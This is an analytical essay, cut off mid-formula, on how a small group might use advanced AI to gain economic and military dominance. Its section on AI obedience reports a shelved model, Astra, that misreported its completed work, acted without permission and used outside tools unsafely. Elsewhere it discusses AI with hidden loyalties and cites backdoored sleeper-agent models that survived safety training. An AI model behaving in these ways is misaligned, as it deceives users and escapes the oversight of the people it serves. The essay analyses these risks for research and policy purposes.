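# Power concentration through advanced technology: how a small group's economic and military lead could shape the global order

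## The claim, its terms and its steps

Research on power concentration through advanced technology is about how a few people who control an unusually capable technology might come to make decisions for everyone else, first at home and then abroad. Economists, military historians and scholars of international relations have long studied parts of the subject, usually while pursuing other questions. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently combined these parts, because AI could take over many kinds of human work at once and so give its leading developer an advantage in both production and war. The international version of the claim is that a small group gains a large technological lead and uses it to achieve economic and military dominance, and that other countries then adopt the political and economic system the group prefers.

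*Extreme power concentration*, a briefing by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates most of this chain with a fictional scenario. In 2029 an American firm, Apex AI, builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists do, and its systems begin to improve one another. Rivals, some of them in China, are months behind. The US government fears that Chinese industry will overtake America's, so it puts all American AI work under one classified council of officials and executives, and Apex secures three of the nine seats. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The council now decides which countries receive AI assistance, and the executives could dictate terms to foreign governments. The United States produces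 about a quarter of world output today, so if its output tripled while the rest of the world's stayed the same, it would produce about half.

Hadshar's story ends before any foreign institutions change, but it might continue as follows. In 2036 a country with a stagnant economy asks the council for AI assistance, and the council agrees on condition that the country adopts American rules on data, policing and company ownership. A neighbour sees the results and copies the rules without being asked. Ten years later neither country can easily go back, because the council's systems run both countries' tax offices.

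Written out as premises, the argument is this:

1. A small group, few enough to decide together, can command a powerful technology.
2. The group's technological lead can give it most of the world's output.
3. Rivals do not copy the technology fast enough to close the gap.
4. The lead gives military dominance.
5. A dominant power's system spreads to other countries by coercion, subsidy, trade preference and elite emulation.
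6. The result lasts.

A technological lead here means the time a rival would need to match what the leader can do now. Coercion means changing another country's institutions by force or the threat of it. A subsidy is a transfer on better than market terms, such as a grant, cheap credit or free technology. A trade preference gives some countries better access to markets, goods or technology than others. Elite emulation means that another country's leaders, officials and educated class copy a successful power of their own accord.

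### How the premises depend on one another

Premises 2 and 4 are alternatives. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how a country could become dominant through growth alone. If it kept growing faster than everyone else, it would eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output, without needing to act aggressively or break any international norm. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to achieve this, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". Military dominance is also possible without wealth. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale considers what materials each possible weapon requires. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. In principle, a group with a tiny share of world output could have a cyberweapon.

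The economic route still depends on a major military condition. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of the same essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought that even a small nation with a years-long head start could outgrow everyone else, as long as the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had the same worry about companies. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets by force than to start seizing other people's. So premise 2 requires at least part of premise 4, because the leader needs enough force to be left alone, even if not enough to rule.

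Wealth doesn't automatically become military power either. The sociologist Michael Mann divides power by its sources into ideological, economic, military and political. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong essay with the same title as Hadshar's, applies this division to AI and points out that people can convert one kind of power into another but often fail to. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes an economic and industrial advantage coming first and a military one "eventually".

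Both routes require premise 3, which compares how long the lead lasts with how long the leader needs to turn it into dominance. A one-year lead is ample if the leader needs six months, but worth little if it needs ten years. The leader may also be able to lengthen its lead by interfering with rivals' projects, as the IAPS analysis supposes. In that case, the leader gains some coercive ability early, and that ability supports premise 3.

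Premise 5 also contains alternatives, since any one of its four channels might be enough in a given country. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky, who studies hegemonic shocks (sudden rises or falls of a leading power), sorts these channels into three groups: coercion, inducement (subsidy and trade preference) and emulation. Premise 6 can fail even if the other five hold, in which case a dominant system would spread and later recede. That would matter much less than lock-in, where nobody can displace the rulers, institutions or values for a very long time.

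The argument's structure affects how likely its conclusion is. If each of the six premises had a 70 percent chance of being true, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and the premises were independent, all six would be true about 12 percent of the time. The conclusion needs only one of premises 2 and 4, along with the other four, so it would be true about 22 percent of the time.

The real premises are related, however, and the clearest case is premise 1, which makes premise 3 easier to believe if it is true. Davidson expects technology to leak out of a leading country by default, because its companies compete to sell abroad and its citizens would dislike shutting out other democracies. A small group that had staged a coup might want to block those sales and, with obedient AI systems running the government, might be able to. Premise 1 is still logically independent of the others, because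 a country under ordinary democratic government could lead, grow rich and spread its system without a small group in charge, and a small group could seize a country that leads in nothing.

### Power and its concentration

The usual starting point for defining power is the German sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), which defines it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Money, weapons and persuasion can therefore all be sources of power. Power in this sense comes in degrees and exists only in relation to somebody who might resist.

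Weber distinguished power from *Herrschaft*, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In his example, a big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has *Herrschaft* only if its managers can give them orders, supervise them, and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. A company that can name its price to a foreign government for AI services has the same kind of power over that government as the big bank has over the smaller ones. Weber also allowed for every step between power and *Herrschaft*, such as those between ordinary debt and debt slavery. A country that came to depend on foreign AI could move along the same scale without anyone announcing the change.

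Power concentration is a shift that leaves fewer people able to get their way despite the resistance of others. Recent writers on AI often mean something stronger. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve their term for cases where AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, use it to severely disempower most people, and entrench the arrangement so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Hadshar sets the threshold at a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future, and says that no institution does so today, not even the most powerful government. These definitions are meant to pick out the worst outcomes, but they are awkward for testing the argument, because a definition that already includes entrenchment makes premise 6 true by definition. The looser definition above leaves open how long a concentration lasts.

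In premise 1, the size of the group means the number of people who control a project. Grace, summarising Bostrom, distinguishes this from the number who work on it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, by Hadshar's figure, and very few of them had any say over the bomb.

### A lead, the ability to dominate, and the choice

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for the most extreme lead, one in technology and other respects that is large enough to allow complete world domination. Such a lead might produce what he had called a "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

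The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* sets a very high bar for the term. It requires domination, not just the ability to threaten destruction, because a power that can devastate its rivals may still be vulnerable to retaliation. Premise 5 requires much less than domination. For example, the United States spread its institutions widely during the Cold War even though it could not control the Soviet Union.

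Having a lead, being able to dominate, and choosing to dominate are different things, though people often confuse them. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a lead, as the only country with atomic bombs, but whether it could have used them to dominate the world is disputed. One reader in the discussion under Grace's guide thought that an attack on Soviet cities, followed quickly by more bombs, would have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The reply is persuasive, given how few bombs existed in the first year.

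The United States did not attempt preventive nuclear war, though some prominent people wanted it to. Ben Walker, in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, counts the mathematician John von Neumann among the advocates, and at times the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Washington instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, under which an international agency would have taken charge of atomic weapons and no great power could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin refused because he saw that the Western side could outvote the Soviet Union. Walker, following Bostrom, explains American restraint by the deaths and expense it would have involved to act otherwise, the reluctance of governments to stake everything on a gamble, and the fear of splits within their own side. Several of those reasons would weaken if a country could disarm all the others without killing anyone, so restraint in the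 1940s is poor evidence of how a leading country with better tools would act.

Pimpale objects to separating ability from choice. He argues that an option an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage, and he includes "plausible political will" in his definition. This is a fair point about threats, which work only on people who believe them. But ability depends on weapons and economies while will depends on politics, so a single judgment about both would not show which was in doubt.

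A technological lead can also fail to give any one group the ability to shape the global order. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would be running them for different ends. She adds that technologies usually turn out this way.

### Hegemony, empire and the preferred system

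Short of world domination, a leading state may be a hegemon or an empire. A hegemon is strong enough to set the main rules of the international order without ruling other states directly. Michael Doyle, in a passage reproduced on the website Postcolonial Brittany, defines empire as one society's political control over both the internal and the external policy of another. Yamamoto (山本) makes the same distinction in *帝国システムの国際政治理論*, an essay on the theory of imperial systems: an empire has lopsided power over other countries' foreign policy and domestic politics, while a hegemon has it only over their foreign policy. Nexon and Wright, in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, distinguish empires by their pattern of relations instead. An empire rules through local intermediaries and has a distinctive bargain with each periphery, and divide and rule replaces the balance of power.

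Because premise 5 concerns domestic institutions, it may be about empire on Yamamoto's test, depending on how those institutions change. If foreign officials copy the leader's company law because it appears to work, nobody has controlled them. If the leader drafts the law and would punish its repeal, the relation is imperial, even though both countries keep their flags and their seats at the United Nations. Subsidies and trade preferences fall somewhere in between, and each case depends on what would happen to a government that changed its mind.

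The preferred system is the set of political and economic institutions that the leading group wants other countries to adopt. It need not match the institutions the group lives under. During the Cold War, for example, the United States backed military rulers in Latin America while holding elections at home. A small group's preferences may also differ from those of its own country. Gunitsky's finding concerns the rising power's own regime type, so it supports premise 5 more directly if the leaders want to see their own system abroad than if they would rather have obedient client states.

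### The AI terms, and a question older than AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind them.

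Access to free model parameters doesn't make users independent, because, as *Extreme power concentration* points out, anyone who wants to run AI on a large scale depends on a small number of hardware suppliers. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. No single company holds all of these positions, so the leader in models may differ from the leader in chips.

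None of the six premises mentions AI. In 2005 Bostrom thought the decisive breakthrough might come in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of materials molecule by molecule, and he could have asked the same question about any technology. The answer is usually no. Christiano, in his contribution to Grace's guide, observed that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, and that a small group with a technical edge still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. Bostrom's main candidate was an abrupt jump in productivity. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a jump of roughly 10,000-fold to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. A project that spent $100 billion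 would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same output.

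## How a few people could command the power a technology gives

Even the most advanced project needs people to give the orders, and according to premise 1, those people could be few enough to decide together. Past rulers could seldom govern this way because they depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to carry out their orders.

Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay paperwork, taxpayers can hide their income, and workers can strike. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country, as 80,000 Hours notes, but they succeeded by persuading the rest of the armed forces not to intervene, which is also a kind of consent.

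Ordinary government depends on far more people than a coup does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces much of what states do for their citizens to this dependence. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. Most tax collection relies on people paying without direct enforcement, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

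Earlier technologies mostly changed which people a ruler needed. The printing press shifted power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, recalls that the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles, so a government that had depended on a warrior class came to depend on ordinary recruits. Carvalho thinks AI could break this pattern. If machines did the thinking and robots did the physical work, a country's output, inventiveness and military strength would no longer depend on its population, and its elite would have little reason to keep paying for services such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

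### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory, the best-known theory of how rulers treat the people whose support they need, can help predict what a ruler would do with fewer people to satisfy. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents the theory as a mathematical model. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a democracy that means the voters, and in a one-party state it means people whose party or military rank allows them to make and break leaders. The winning coalition is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The leader spends revenue on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone, and on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which only coalition members receive. The leader keeps whatever remains.

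In their example, a leader has $1,000 and could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs 10 supporters, the same money would give each of them $100 in private rewards, which they would prefer. If the leader needs 100 supporters, private rewards come to only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them.

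To adapt the example, suppose a ruler needs 100 people in a country of 1,000. Sixty command soldiers and police, thirty run the ministries and tax offices, and ten form the inner circle. The ruler provides the public good, and everybody gets $20 worth of it. Then machines take over the fighting, policing and paperwork at a cost of $300, and the ruler no longer needs the ninety. The remaining $700 would give each of the ten $70 in private rewards, but only $14 worth of the public good if its benefit shrinks in proportion to the spending. They take the money, and the other 990 people get nothing. This happens without a coup and without the ruler becoming any greedier. Losing the need for just 51 of the original 100 would be enough to make private rewards worth more than the public good to those the ruler still needs.

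The theory also explains why small coalitions tend to be loyal. A member who defects to a challenger may be dropped once the challenger is secure, and the chance of keeping a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, W/S. If all rewards are private and people value them in proportion to their size, the model's condition for survival simplifies to

m = R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S)

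where m is the least the ruler must spend on the coalition, R is total revenue, and d is the present value of a dollar received in the next period. With revenue of $1,000 and d at 0.9, a ruler who needs 10 people from a selectorate of 1,000 must spend about $101. But automation might shrink the selectorate too. If only 20 people had the rank or the system access to matter, each of the ten would have an even chance of a place under a rival, and the ruler would have to spend about $182. A tiny ruling circle would therefore be able to ignore the public, but its members would have more reason to fear one another than the inner circle of a one-party state that can draw replacements from millions of members.

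The evidence for the theory's main point is reasonably good. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared districts within one country, which avoids many of the problems of comparing countries as different as Sweden and Chad. Districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road building, which they classed as private goods, while districts with larger coalitions got better access to health care and more household electricity. In 2008, critics disputed some of the theory's earlier statistical tests. Its proponents conceded a point about how they had controlled for other variables, but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide. No government has replaced its coalition with machines, so the theory hasn't been tested in that case.

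### Seizing power with AI

A small group might use the technology to take control of a state outright. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names three risk factors. An institution might deploy AI that is loyal to particular leaders rather than to the law or the institution. AI might have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve everyone while serving a few. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the best capabilities, leaving everyone else unable to compete with them or even see what they were doing.

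Each factor removes a different human check. A soldier who swears an oath to a constitution may refuse a president's order, but an AI loyal to that president would not. If the loyalty is hidden, the officials who inspect and approve the AI would miss it. With exclusive access to the AI, a conspirator would not need skilled human helpers, any of whom might talk, and the people trying to expose the conspiracy would lack help of similar skill.

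80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which summarises the report, cites one piece of technical evidence for hidden loyalties. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers weren't studying coups, and a model that misbehaves on a trigger is very different from one that pursues somebody's interests for years without detection. But their result makes it harder to argue that ordinary safety training would remove a hidden loyalty.

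Mature democracies almost never have coups, and they rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. But this record comes entirely from states that ran on human cooperation, so it doesn't show how rare coups would be without it. It does suggest that the risk depends on how much of the army and civil service a government has already automated, which today is very little.

### Losing the public's leverage without a coup

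The public could also lose control of government even if every election took place on schedule. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) extends selectorate theory to rulers who fear revolution as well as rivals. Free speech and free assembly make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help rebels to organise. Suppressing these freedoms loses a government much less revenue if it relies on oil or foreign aid than if it relies on taxes. In the paper's data, governments with oil or aid income responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and became more likely to turn authoritarian, while governments without it provided more public goods and democratised.

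In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that income from AI would resemble income from oil. States and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits. If AI did the work, that investment would no longer pay, and powerful organisations would stop investing in people. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would see it as a warning sign if rich countries' revenues began to look like those of oil states. They expect the effects of AI income to be worse than those of oil income, because oil runs out and still needs people to manage it.

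But oil states have treated their citizens very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, by which time Equatorial Guinea's infant deaths had fallen only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, attribute the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a regime with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt. They also point to Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil and used the money well.

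Norway's example is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions, but it isn't a close parallel. Norwegians went on working, paying taxes and serving in the army after the oil arrived. Their government gained a second source of income but still needed them, and Drago and Laine worry about governments losing that need. Even if they are right, a government that no longer needed its people would not necessarily be controlled by a small group. Many companies, landowners and ministries might share the income, and they could still block one another.

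Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process, "gradual disempowerment", which can happen without a plot or a sudden jump in ability. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so workers and shoppers direct most of the economy without thinking about it.

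AI would weaken both reasons through competition. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose to one that did not, and a state that kept humans in charge of defence or economic planning would worry about falling behind its rivals. Firms that gained from the change would use their profits to influence public opinion and laws, which would increase their profits further. Politicians might still make the final decisions, but they would rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to draft it and what existing law meant.

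This account supports only half of premise 1. It explains how the majority might lose its veto, but in its extreme version the elite loses control too. A minister who can't judge the advice has little more control than the voters do. Kulveit and colleagues say that power could pass to AI systems instead of to a few people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out politics. In them, every feedback makes matters worse, and societies drift towards disaster without organising against it. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and that the mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. One answer, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that the pressures reinforce one another across the economy, culture and the state, so a defence in one area gives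 way under pressure from the others. Even so, Jedlička is probably right about the early stages. Strikes are powerful while employers still need the strikers, and elected governments have good reason to listen to large numbers of angry voters. Resistance becomes harder as automation proceeds, so the outcome depends heavily on whether people object early enough.

### A company, a head of government and a military clique

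The small group in premise 1 might be a company's leadership, a head of government with a few advisers, or a clique of military officers, each starting with very different assets. These groups correspond roughly to the routes in 80,000 Hours' summary: developers seizing control, political leaders entrenching themselves, and military coups.

| Small group | What it controls | What it still needs | Who can stop it |
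|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leadership | The AI models, their training and who may use them | Chips, electricity, skilled staff and legal permission | Governments, courts, the board, suppliers and its own engineers |
| A head of government and inner circle | The budget, the police and formal command of the army | AI from companies, loyal officials and usually a party | Legislators, judges, voters, and officials or officers who refuse |
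| A military clique | Weapons and trained units | Money, technical contractors and the inaction of other units | The rest of the armed forces, strikers and foreign governments |

A company's leaders have the closest access to the technology but the least control over armed force. They may know what a new model can do months before anyone else, and may be able to run many copies of it privately. But their data centres are on some government's territory. Governments took control of factories during the world wars, and in June 2026 a government order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. A company would have a better chance if the state relied on its products, because officials might hesitate to act against a supplier they could not replace. Hidden loyalties would also be most dangerous when the state relied on the company in this way.

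A head of government already has the legal authority that the others would have to seize. The need for other people to carry out orders usually stops such a person from abusing that authority, but AI might replace those people. How many constraints a leader would have to remove depends on the country. An American president faces courts, a legislature, state governments and elections. China's leader answers to a much smaller circle within the Communist Party, so in the terms of selectorate theory, the leader's coalition is already small. But China's leader also relies on millions of officials and soldiers, and automating their work could free the leadership from that dependence, as it could for a president.

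Officers can take a capital quickly but have more trouble governing afterwards. They need tax revenue, a working economy and technicians to keep their equipment running. AI could help with all of this, though the officers would probably use systems that a company had built and could alter or withdraw.

Of these groups, a head of government seems best placed to make premise 1 true. An alliance between a head of government and a leading company seems even better placed, because each would supply what the other lacks. However, the people on each side would also have the means to betray the other.

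### Whether the AI would obey

The obedience objection to premise 1 is that a group that no longer needs people's cooperation needs AI that does what it is told. Human officials also lie and exceed their orders, but for different reasons and at different times, and a ruler can have them watch one another. Thousands of copies of one model might all go wrong in the same way at the same time. A ruler who had dismissed the soldiers and inspectors would have nobody left to notice the problem or help switch the machines off. Relying more completely on AI to take power would therefore make it easier for the AI to keep that power for itself.

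OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in areas including software engineering and cybersecurity, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives details from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

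Both faults would matter to a ruler, who needs subordinates to report accurately and stay within their instructions. A more capable model was less dependable on both counts, which is evidence for the objection. The evidence is limited, though, because neither fault is a refusal. The KGB unit in 1991 refused to do what the plotters wanted, whereas Astra did more than its users had authorised. A group seizing power might tolerate that, and might accept risks that a company with customers to protect would not.

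The main reply to the objection is that reliability may improve. OpenAI found the faults in its own tests and said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Businesses want AI that tells the truth and stays within its instructions, so developers have strong commercial reasons to fix the defects the objection relies on, although a model that is good enough for paying customers may still be nowhere near good enough to run a police force unsupervised. Partial reliability might be enough in any case. In the example of the ruler with 100 supporters, the public lost out once machines could replace 51 of them, long before the ruler could have managed without any people.

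If developers do make AI reliable, it will still matter whose orders it follows and which orders it refuses. 80,000 Hours recommends that military AI should refuse to attack civilians or take part in coups, and that extreme actions should need approval from several independent people. It also wants companies to restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. These measures would restore some of the protection that came from soldiers' and officials' reluctance to carry out such orders. They would work only as long as the group in power could not retrain the models, so any would-be ruler would have to win over the engineers and security staff who could do the retraining or expose it. A head of government who bought AI from a company would also have to worry that it was secretly loyal to the company.

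## From a technological lead to most of the world's output

According to premise 2, a technological lead can give its holder most of the world's output. No country has produced even half of the world's output in the past two centuries, so growth would have to follow a very different pattern. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought gives the most developed account of how it might.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of the British one, and if both keep growing at the same percentage rate, it will still be roughly eight times as large in a century. Under this kind of growth, called exponential, a head start doesn't get bigger in relative terms.

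Davidson expects AGI to make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. At present a country can use its output to buy more machines but not more people, and an extra machine is worth little if nobody is free to run it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human labour has always complemented machines, so it eventually limits output as machines accumulate. If AI did the thinking and robots did the physical work, a country could use its output to buy more workers, and they would produce more output to buy still more.

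The equation behind Davidson's charts is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k determines how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that k is 0.001 a year and that the world contains two economies, which neither trade with nor copy each other. One produces 60 units and starts out growing at 6 percent a year. The other produces 40 and starts at 4 percent.

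| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger economy's lead changes little for ten years and then grows rapidly. Davidson explains this by measuring the lead in time. If one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's and both grow at 3 percent a year, the smaller country is about 14 years behind. It stays 14 years behind if both follow the same accelerating path. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

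The formula can't hold for ever, because after 16 years and eight months the larger economy's kY0t reaches 1, the formula divides by zero, and output becomes infinite. Real economies are limited by land, energy and the time it takes to build things. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that these limits leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold.

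One economy could still become dominant if growth had a hundredfold limit. If each economy in the example stopped at 100 times its starting size, the larger one would reach that limit halfway through year 16, with 98 percent of world output. The smaller one would reach its own limit about eight years later, returning the shares to 60 and 40 percent. To stay dominant, the leader would have to use its advantage during those eight years.

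### Trade, supply chains and the fear of being next

Trade between countries changes which economy counts as the larger one. If everyone got AGI at once, the United States would still produce only a quarter of world output, and the other countries, trading freely among themselves, would together be the larger economy. With the same k as before, and 25 units against 75, the American share would fall below 5 percent within 12 years. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Beyond that point it could do so even if it refused to trade, so it could insist on terms of trade that preserved its lead.

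He sees two ways to pass half of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so they could do it as a bloc. The leading country could also do it alone by having AGI first, but it would need quite a long head start. If American growth started at 10 percent a year and accelerated according to the formula, while everyone else continued at 3 percent, the United States would pass half after a little over seven years. Even if its growth started at 30 percent, it would need more than two years. Chinese models are only months behind, so either growth would have to be faster still or the lead longer.

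Another difficulty is that much of the new production might take place in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to make robots with their existing machines. The robots would count as German output, and Germany could tax it. He expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States because most of the world's factories and workers are there. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of the gains. So the country with the best AI could earn a great deal abroad without its own share of world output passing half. Its customers would also find it easier to copy what it sold them. Davidson considers this the most serious objection to his argument, and it concerns premise 3.

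No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on steps carried out in many countries, including lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace them. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be expensive. He supposes it might cut everyone's output to a third, but a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If economies were doubling every year or faster, they would soon recover the loss. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, with the leader's growth slowing for a while but its output never falling.

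This reply depends on the damage being roughly equal. A country with 55 percent of world output whose production fell by two-thirds, while everyone else's fell by half, would end up with 45 percent, below the threshold. The damage might well be unequal, because the rest of the world includes the Netherlands and Taiwan. A firm like ASML could also bargain hard. If the leader's rival were only six months behind, ASML could wait and sell to the rival instead.

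The last objection Davidson considers is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

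The reply about government only helps a country that can pass half of the world's output by itself. A bloc would have to rely on ideology or promises to stay together. America's allies would have particular reason to worry, because the United States produces nearly half of the bloc's output and would need only one or two large partners to leave the others behind. Japan or Britain might still join, since being left out from the start would be worse, but they would probably ask for guarantees, such as a share in the data centres or control over part of the supply chain.

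### Britain's rise

Davidson cites Britain as evidence that one country's share of world output can rise a great deal, saying its share increased eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar increase in American output relative to everyone else's would raise the United States' share from 25 percent to about 70 percent. If China led instead, its share would rise from about 20 percent to two-thirds.

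The eightfold figure is about right for 1500 to 1900, when Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 8 percent. But much of that rise came before there were any steam-powered factories. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760 to 1840, and economic historians estimate that Britain's share was 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870.

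The historical estimates adjust for price differences between countries. On that basis, the United States produces about 15 percent of world output today, not 25 percent. The table shows what its share would be if it repeated Britain's growth relative to the rest of the world.

| Period of British growth | Growth relative to the rest of the world | US share, starting from 25% | US share, starting from 15% |
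|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 | 8-fold | 73% | 59% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3-fold | 52% | 37% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8-fold | 38% | 24% |

Only the longest period takes the United States comfortably past half of world output. The period from 1700 to 1870, which includes the whole industrial revolution, barely takes it past half on one measure and leaves it short of half on the other. The British case therefore supports Davidson's argument much less than an eightfold rise during the industrial revolution would have.

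Britain also failed to keep its gains. *British Economic Growth and Development* describes how other countries grew faster after 1870 as they caught up, and by the early twentieth century the United States had higher income per person. In Davidson's favour, about half of Britain's gain between 1700 and 1870 came from its population growing faster than the world's. Britain needed generations to raise those workers, whereas a country with AGI could add workers as fast as it could build chips and robots.

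### Whether growth could explode

Davidson's argument depends on output doubling at least every couple of years, and he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Their main reason is that production depends on many different tasks, and progress on some of them adds little to output if the rest stay slow. For example, even if an architect could design a house in a second, the house couldn't be finished until an electrician had wired it.

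Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and work out how much they matter. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited. Below 1, every task is essential. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

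(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

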